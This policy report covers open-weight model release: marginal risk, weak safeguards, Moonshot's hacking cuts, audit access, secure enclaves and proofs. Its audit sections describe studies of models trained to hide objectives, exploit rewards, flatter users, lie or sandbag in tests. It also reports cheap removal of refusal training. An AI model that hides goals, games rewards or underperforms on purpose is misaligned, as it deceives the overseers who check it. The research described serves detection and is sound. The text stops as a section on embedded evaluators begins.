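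The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July (PolicySoup, 2026, *S. 5105 (119th)*). Its supporters had a faster route in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. A person familiar with the matter told Claims Journal that they had added the exemption to that bill by mid-September. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. The exemption was not guaranteed a place in the final law, because the House and Senate still had to agree on one text. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

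The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). AI companies still had no new exemption that day, and they would get one from this bill only if the negotiators had kept it in the text, both chambers passed the bill, and Trump, whose administration had accused the companies of trying to shield themselves from competition, let it become law.

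## What releasing a model adds to the risk

The arguments for keeping some models closed hold only if publishing a model creates dangers that its developer could avoid by sharing it with a few chosen parties instead. Publishing ends the developer's control over the model, but how much harm that adds depends on what people could have done without it. If they could download an equally capable model from another company next week, holding this one back would achieve little.

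### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It also can't see what they do with their copies or make them install a fix.

Programmers also publish software that they cannot recall, and the results are usually tolerable. Faults in AI models are harder to fix, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. When someone finds a security hole in a program, its makers can usually change a few lines and send the fix out in an automatic update. Users want the update because they are the people a hacker would attack. AI models have no equivalent to this process. Light retraining often fails to remove a fault and sometimes only hides it. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive, and the new version may not suit people who have altered their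 copies.

Even a perfect fix for a downloadable model might not protect anyone. Suppose the model will explain how to make a biological weapon if someone words the request in a certain way. A person who wants the weapon has no reason to install the corrected version. Potential victims cannot update that person's copy, and honest users could all update their own without making anyone safer.

Honest users can be slow to change models too. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If researchers found a serious fault in that model, DoorDash might have to work around it for months while replacing the model.

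### What happens to the safeguards

A developer protects a hosted model with filters, monitoring and training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Only the refusal training is built into the weights. People who download the model may add their own filters, but nobody can force them to.

Refusal training is also easy to undo with further training. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for one powerful Chinese model. *Beyond the Binary* adds that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. TechInformed reports that government agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company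 Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Licences offer little protection either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for the Chinese military anyway.

Zingg and colleagues therefore want developers to assume that attackers will tamper with a model, and to check before release how dangerous it could become. A company that tests only the version it intends to publish is partly measuring safeguards that an attacker would remove.

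Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the safeguard that lasts best. An attacker then has to find that material and pay to train the model on it, which is harder than removing the model's refusals. Researchers are also working on models that resist retraining, weights that only authorised users can alter, and ways to erase selected knowledge from a finished model. *Beyond the Binary* describes these methods as promising but immature.

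### The marginal-risk test

The Carnegie signatories wanted developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine, an older open model or a closed service whose filters they had bypassed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) had set out a test for this.

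The test starts from a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write scam emails. An analyst estimates how much harm scam emails already do and how well existing defences stop them. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model would increase that harm, considers how easily people could improve their defences, and states the assumptions behind the answer. If scammers already write convincing emails and spam filters catch most of them, even a fluent model adds little risk.

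Publishing a model's weights adds only the misuse that a closed service, with its imperfect filters, would have prevented. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available AI is, since people also misuse popular closed models on a large scale.

The test can miss risk that builds up over repeated releases. If every new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, each one may pass, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. Comparing each model with what people could do on some fixed date, as well as with its newest rival, would reveal this increase.

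### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a new model's weights. Another company will publish an equally capable model in 8 months, whatever the developer decides. Misuse of an open model this capable would cause 10 units of harm a month until defences are ready in 6 months, and 2 units a month after that. The numbers are invented.

Releasing the model now adds 6 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 64 units of harm. After 8 months the release adds no further harm, because people could misuse the other company's model instead. The developer should weigh the 64 units against 8 months of the benefits that defenders of open release describe, such as independence from a supplier.

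The answer changes with the length of the gap:

| Months until an equal model is downloadable | Harm added by releasing now | Monthly benefit needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 12 | 72 | 6 |

The decision to release a model matters less if others will soon publish one just as good. People often use this to defend a release, but it doesn't make release the better choice. A gap of 2 months reduces the added harm from 64 units to 20, but it also limits the added benefits to 2 months, because users would then have had the other model anyway.

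The developer could also wait until the defences are ready. Releasing the model after 6 months adds only 4 units of harm and brings 2 months of benefits. If the benefits are worth 9 units a month, releasing now yields a net 72 − 64 = 8 units, while waiting yields 18 − 4 = 14. So waiting can be better even when an immediate release would do more good than harm. With these numbers, waiting is the best choice whenever the monthly benefit is between 2 and 10 units.

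The calculation assumes that nobody misuses or steals the closed model. If misuse of the hosted service caused 3 units of harm a month for the first 6 months and 1 unit a month after that, publishing the weights would add 6 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 44 units. If a thief put the weights online after 3 months, keeping them private would have prevented only 30 units of harm. The case for keeping a model closed therefore depends on how well the company prevents misuse and theft.

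It also assumes that defences take 6 months with or without an open release. If an open release helped defenders finish in 4 months, it would add 48 units instead of 64. A developer could get some of that speedup by letting security teams use the closed model first. A release might also help competitors build their next open model sooner, in which case the added harm would continue beyond the eighth month.

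Developers can also mislead themselves by each doing this calculation alone. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each expects the other to publish within a month. Each can correctly say that its own release adds only 10 units of harm. But if both held back, the public would go without such a model for the full 8 months, avoiding 64 units of harm. The companies could achieve this by agreeing to wait, although a joint delay is the kind of agreement antitrust law treats most harshly.

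### How long the gap is now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model on a broad index of ability to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

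These launch figures are the relevant ones for the worked example because they show how long the public waited for a downloadable equivalent. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, but that count includes the 29 days since its release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other measures give a similar or longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. Private tests are probably the better guide, because nobody can train a model on questions they haven't seen.

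A model can also lag further behind in dangerous abilities than in general ability. Kimi K3 did well on general tests, but it failed to take control in any of the 41 tasks in which government agencies had it attack part of the Chrome browser. The most capable hacking models, which the agencies tested with their safeguards off, succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block requests for advanced hacking.

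The House report describes a Chinese model that had come much closer. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security hole) about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The committees' chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking, though five months is not much less than six. Even so, five months is a short time to prepare every hospital and power company for a tool that attackers can download.

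Attackers can sometimes use the security fixes that defenders publish. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six of its releases. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Software companies can deliver fixes faster, but until they do, defences may take longer to become effective than a simple count of months suggests.

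The House report also includes a case of real harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show that this attacker needed one. The provider of a closed model might have noticed the attack and blocked the account, or its filters might have missed it. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would have to find out what else the attacker could have used.

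Much of the House report concerns a different danger, that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese models. Airbnb uses one to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. The chairmen compare these models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They also warn that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

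However, a supplier cannot withdraw weights that a business has already downloaded. Airbnb also runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this makes customers' data much less likely to go directly to China. The chairmen want American companies to build more downloadable models, so they object mainly to who makes the models.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

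Moonshot tried to reduce the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. It removed hacking material from the training data and from the practice tasks, but kept general programming. The company said it did not want its open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

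| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement in hacking, so the released version is still far better at it than its predecessor. But they kept Kimi K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model, which people could already download and which scored 85.7%. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have become the strongest open model on this hacking benchmark. The cuts therefore look more effective when judged by the marginal-risk test.

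But the result covers only one kind of hacking, and the comparison depends on what DeepSeek had already published. If DeepSeek then measured its next model against Moonshot's and each company allowed itself a small advance, both could keep passing the test while open models grew steadily more dangerous.

A model's score on release day doesn't show the most that people will be able to do with it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training. The model's score rose from 33.3% to 81%, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights and enough computing power could have attempted something similar, but few people have Moonshot's resources, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model's original training limits how far later training can take it.

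Reducing a model's hacking skills probably also makes it less useful to defenders, who have to find security holes before they can repair them. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that nobody else examines.

### The danger of each component

Zingg and colleagues recommend judging weights, data and the training process separately, because each helps different people and creates different dangers. The table extends this approach to the other things a developer can share.

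| Component | Value to outsiders | Danger | Can the developer undo a release? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, study and adapt the model without permission | People can remove the safeguards and misuse the model unseen | No | Researchers who study its internals; businesses that need private or lasting use |
| Training data | Trace a behaviour to its source; check for leaked test questions | Can expose private or copyrighted material and gaps in safety training | No, because copies remain | Auditors and researchers |
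| Code | Find bugs and repeat the developer's work | Can help attackers get harmful data past the filters | No, but it can publish a corrected version | Auditors and other developers |
| Training methods | Learn techniques that were expensive to discover | Helps others build equally dangerous models sooner | No | Mainly other developers and researchers |
| Test results | Judge a developer's claims about safety | Details of dangerous abilities may guide attackers | No, but results go out of date | Regulators and customers; evaluators need the details |
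| Flaw reports | Find and fix the same flaw in other models | Attackers may use the flaw before developers fix it | No, but fixing a hosted model ends the danger there | Affected developers first, then the public |
| Safety methods | Protect other models | Attackers learn what they have to evade | No, but it can change the safeguards on a hosted model | Other developers and evaluators |

Nobody can make the details of a flaw or filter secret again once they are published, but a developer can often make them useless by changing its hosted model. Changing the hosted model does not make released weights useless, because people who have them can run the model without the developer's service.

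Developers could publish the training data and code while keeping the weights private. Auditors could then search the data, but nobody could use it to run the model. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model released this way. Most open developers instead publish the weights, which are the easiest component to misuse, and withhold the training data, which would help outsiders understand the model. Mozilla examined 16 prominent open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

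Developers withhold training data partly to avoid helping competitors and partly because copyright holders can search published data for their work and sue. Owners of valuable private data are also unlikely to let a developer publish it, so a fully open model may have to do without data that would have improved it.

Open weights help defenders, since much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models came from experiments on open ones. But Zingg and colleagues think that attackers currently gain more. Finding a weakness depends mostly on how much computing power someone will pay for, and attackers profit directly from what they find. They can also keep using the old version of a model after its developer has fixed the new one. The balance could change if researchers found a cheap and reliable way to repair models, though the old copies would remain.

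### Releasing weights in stages

*Beyond the Binary*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would make a model's openness depend on evidence that it is safe. Developers could keep publishing most models. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, they would let only vetted researchers download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that gives them no direct access to its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to release at any stage.

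Vetted downloads can leak, as LLaMA's did, so for many experiments a good sandbox would be safer and nearly as useful.

Delaying the release of a model's weights helps only if people use the time. The developer can retrain the model to see how dangerous others could make it, and watch how people try to misuse the hosted version. Software companies can use the model to find and fix security flaws in their products. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service 12 days before publishing the weights, which is enough time to catch an obvious problem but not to prepare defences. In the worked example, a 12-day delay would avoid about 4 of the 64 units of harm.

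In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety concerns. It had promised to test the model under its own safety framework, but nobody outside the company supervised the testing. *Beyond the Binary* regards such voluntary tests as progress, but objects that each developer sets its own threshold. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher on general tests, and anyone could download it. General tests don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to determine whether it was.

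One company's caution therefore helps only until a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that government testing institutes work out shared danger thresholds and test methods. These would achieve little without China, whose companies make the most capable open-weight models. Chinese officials also worry about misuse. In October 2026 they proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software, citing the danger to critical infrastructure.

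## How much access an outside audit needs

Keeping a model's weights private stops most outsiders from looking inside the model. Defenders of open release think this makes a proper audit impossible. Researchers have measured how much auditors lose by working without full access, and engineers have built ways for auditors to examine a model they cannot copy.

### The argument against black-box audits

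As of early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send requests and read the replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors. They can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the explanations often don't match how it reached those answers.

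With white-box access, an auditor can use the weights to calculate which change to a request is most likely to make the model misbehave, while a black-box auditor has to guess. A white-box auditor can also retrain the model to see whether dangerous abilities come back, or search inside it for particular concepts. Such a search could help test whether a model panders to its users' politics. Comparing replies can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. Finding that nothing inside the model distinguished conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence that it treats them alike.

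Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see what they called "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. This information helps auditors decide where to look for problems.

Black-box tests still have advantages. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called them the necessary minimum because they work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues agreed that such tests are useful and admitted that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect, so part of their case depended on what those methods might later achieve.

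### Searching for hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested deeper access with an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could use the model only through an API failed.

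The game supports the argument for deeper access, but only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The teams that had the weights also had the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

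With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second AI model wrote many fragments of plain text, and the target model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped less. On models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they slightly lowered the investigator's success rate. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

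The best tools worked without the model's weights, but they needed control that an ordinary chat service doesn't give its users. One of them made a model write the user's next message, which revealed that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools had revealed this. A developer could give auditors this kind of control with little risk to its weights.

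Internal access helps more when a model gives false explanations of itself. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. Some models gave accurate explanations of their rule, some gave none, and others gave false ones. When the explanations were accurate, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, the best internal tools improved predictions of the model's decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several popular ones gave no reliable benefit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that the value of internal tools also depends on the fault. All three tools tested helped auditors find a racial bias, but one made it harder to find an age bias.

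Auditors may also need to train the model, because it might perform badly on purpose in tests for dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a test in which auditors had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified only one correctly by studying the models' replies and internal activity, and two once they could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. It also improved some honest models, so it showed what a model could do more reliably than whether the model had hidden it. A developer can allow such training on its own servers, as OpenAI did for paying customers with GPT-3.5.

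### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues point out that the debate about access neglects two other things auditors need, data and computing power. They built a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor and varied all three resources together. To vary access, they first gave the probe only the model's answer, then added the probabilities or raw score behind it, and finally added the model's hidden layers, which contain intermediate numbers that users normally never see. They varied data by changing the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use, and computing power by changing the probe's size.

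The first task was to measure a fairness gap. If a model approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and had the probe estimate each gap. Except with the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The benefit of more queries makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor mostly needs more answers to estimate it better.

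The researchers then tested whether the probe could catch a developer that cheats during an audit. When the auditor submitted a case to one of 1,500 small classifiers, the dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar case that had received the opposite decision. A lender could hide discrimination this way by showing the auditor approvals that real applicants would not have received.

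Goyal and colleagues scored this task with AUROC, the probability that the auditor's method gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In this task, more data could not make up for a lack of access. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries it made, because a plausible "yes" does not indicate which case produced it. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05.

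For the third task, the researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Instructions told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and otherwise got that statement right. The probe had to tell lies from honest replies, and its average scores were:

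| | No view of hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The probe did slightly better with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer than with 30 times as many transcripts and no internal access. Each further layer raised its score by 0.01 or less on average. Internal access mattered much more for a model from Mistral than for Google's Gemma, because the probe scored 0.78 on the Mistral model from the text of the replies alone, compared with 0.91 on Gemma.

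Even a lie detector that scores 0.98 can be too inaccurate when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If a model gave 100,000 replies and 100 were lies, the detector would catch 90 of the lies and raise 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the flagged replies would be lies, and an auditor would need some other way to identify them.

The results also have narrower limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs, so they were far simpler than a frontier model. The language models were much larger, but the researchers studied them on a standard set of labelled lies. An auditor of a new model would not have such labels for the deception that matters most.

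The probe also had trouble with unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, it scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. For two models, it did no better than chance on lies in which the model changed its usual answer when a user seemed to have harmful intentions. More training data tended to make the probe slightly worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because it learned details specific to the old kind. A developer or regulator should therefore not treat a good score on known lies as proof that a model is honest.

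### What follows for open weights

These experiments weaken the claim that trust requires open weights. An auditor can measure a closed model's fairness gap with enough queries. In the lie detection test, access to one hidden layer gave the auditor most of the benefit of internal access, and a developer could provide that layer without publishing anything. In the larger test of hidden behaviours, the best tools didn't use the weights.

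But the public interface is not enough for every audit. A developer that controls which answers an auditor sees can cheat, and the auditor needs internal evidence to detect it. Goyal and colleagues left the question of access to weights and training data for later research, so their results don't show that auditors can do without them. Auditors may also need to retrain a model to discover what it can do, which the developer has to allow.

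Published weights also let people examine and keep a model without anyone's permission, an advantage that these experiments didn't measure. Letting anyone check a model is therefore a stronger argument for open release than the claim that a check requires published weights.

Someone who has downloaded a model also knows which model they are testing, whereas an auditor who works through the developer's servers could be testing a safer model than the one customers use. Open weights don't fully solve this problem for customers, because most of them rent the model from a hosting company. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that a host may quietly run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises. Both open and closed models therefore need some way to prove which model produced an answer.

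### Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines

The simplest way to give deep access is to leave the weights where they are and bring the test to them. Casper and colleagues describe a version that works like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor a mock model that accepts the same commands as the real one.
2. The auditor writes a test and corrects its errors using the mock model.
3. The developer runs the finished test on the real model, on its own servers.
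4. The auditor receives the results but never a copy of the weights.

A test run on the developer's servers can read hidden layers or retrain the model, so the auditor can do almost everything that white-box access allows. The developer needs to check what leaves those servers, because an auditor could reconstruct weights from some internal measurements. It could use this risk as an excuse to refuse awkward requests, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors work on site.

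Researchers already use remote access of this kind. *eDIF* (2025) reports on a European pilot in which they studied and altered the internals of models on shared machines. Participants liked not needing powerful hardware of their own. Models sometimes froze, and limited bandwidth occasionally slowed the work, but participants considered the system nearly ready for regular use.

The main drawback is that the developer can see the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most proposals protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. Questions the developer has seen can end up in its training data, even by accident, which makes later scores unreliable. Earlier research found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The auditor also has to trust the developer to run the test on the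 right model and report the results honestly.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. It could let a developer and an auditor run a test together without either seeing the other's secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the steps:

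1. One party starts an enclave, usually on a machine rented from a cloud company.
2. The chip produces a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each party checks that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its encrypted weights and the auditor uploads its encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
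4. Each party reviews the other's code and approves the test.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Reviewing the code is difficult because it may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues let each party hide sensitive parts of it if the enclave confirms that they use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out.

In an early trial, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the UK institute supplied public biology questions, so nothing secret was at stake. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). In 2026 Google put a closed commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. The non-profit auditor AVERI tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects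 such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with private questions about harmful content in its own country.

The trial showed that a company and an auditor can both protect real secrets, but the auditor still had to trust Google a great deal. Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the chip's signature. Gemini depended on proprietary code that the team could not convert into the inspectable form, so no outsider could check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The trial also examined only the model's replies. An enclave could in principle run code that reads hidden layers, but the trial did not demonstrate this.

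Enclaves add little computing overhead if the hardware suits the job. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, citing tests by the chipmaker Nvidia. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on the same kind of chip, with smaller losses for bigger jobs. On newer chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1% to 3% for running a model and 10% to 13% for training one. With standard software settings, the loss could reach 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

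An enclave without AI chips is far more expensive. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An AI chip cost $0.12. The ordinary processors cost $2.61 without the enclave, so the enclave itself only about doubled the price.

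Unlike Google's trial, the prototype published a signed record linking the audit result to a fingerprint of the model, and a customer's enclave would load only the audited model. This would stop a developer from passing an audit with one model and selling another.

Legal agreements and code review take most of the effort, according to Trask and colleagues, and computing is no longer the main obstacle. Larger models are also a problem because they must be spread across many machines, and every connection between those machines needs the same protection as the machines themselves.

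### Cryptographic proofs

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and lets a developer prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that makes any later change to them detectable. When the model answers a question, the developer produces a proof that every step of the calculation used those weights. Much of a neural network's computation consists of very long sums, and one common method checks them by repeatedly halving the problem. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the developer has to give a consistent reply. A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds, and a developer that cheated would almost certainly be caught.

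Checking a proof takes a few seconds at most, but producing one has taken far longer. Xia and colleagues report that one system needed 803 seconds, about 13 minutes, to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

Newer systems avoid much of this work by proving a whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one from Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single chip. At that rate, an answer of the same length would take about 38 seconds. Researchers can also prove facts about a model's training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves how well a model performs on text chosen by an auditor. It took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token text, depending on the model's size.

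Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers behind an answer. The checker picks one output at random and follows a random path back to the input, testing each step against the true weights. This takes the developer milliseconds. It can expose a developer that has substituted a very different model, but it might miss a small change. Repeating the check makes it more likely to catch a cheat. If each check had a 10% chance of success, 44 independent checks would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The method does reveal some of the model's internal numbers, so a developer with valuable secrets might prefer a full proof.

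| Demonstration | Model | Cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with an AI chip (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% more computing | The chipmakers and Google |
| Enclave without an AI chip (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | About 48 times the price of an AI chip | Amazon, which supplied the secure hardware |
| Full proof, older system (Xia and colleagues) | A model with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass | The cryptography |
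| Full proof, newer system (Xia and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B | About 1 second for 53 tokens | The cryptography |
| Partial check (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | Milliseconds | That a dishonest developer's model differs enough to detect |

Proofs and enclaves can stop the kind of cheating that Goyal and colleagues studied, in which a developer returns the answer to a different question, but they can't improve a bad test. If an auditor asks the wrong questions, the proof will only confirm that the answers came from the intended model.

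### Writing access into the rules

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access to clarify it. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can see some of its internals and get substantial information. At the highest, they get full access to the model and comprehensive information.

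A rule that specified only the level of access could produce poor audits. For the fairness task, an auditor with full access and ten queries would probably learn less than one with black-box access and a hundred queries. Goyal and colleagues therefore want rules to set access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. Regulators would also have to allow for differences between models, since detecting lies might require seeing inside one model but only reading the replies of another.

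Auditors need some information that isn't in the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want them to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest as a starting point for all frontier developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors have to read internal records and talk to staff to find out whether a company is using a more dangerous model internally, or whether its managers ignored a warning. Neither downloaded weights nor a perfect enclave would show this.

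## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Outsiders can read a company's internal records and question its staff only if the company lets them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. By early December OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations and was arguing in public with one of them about how much that organisation could see.

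### What a test before release misses

Until recently, developers often gave outside evaluators only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this way misses some of the worst dangers. Apollo tests whether AI models work against their developers.

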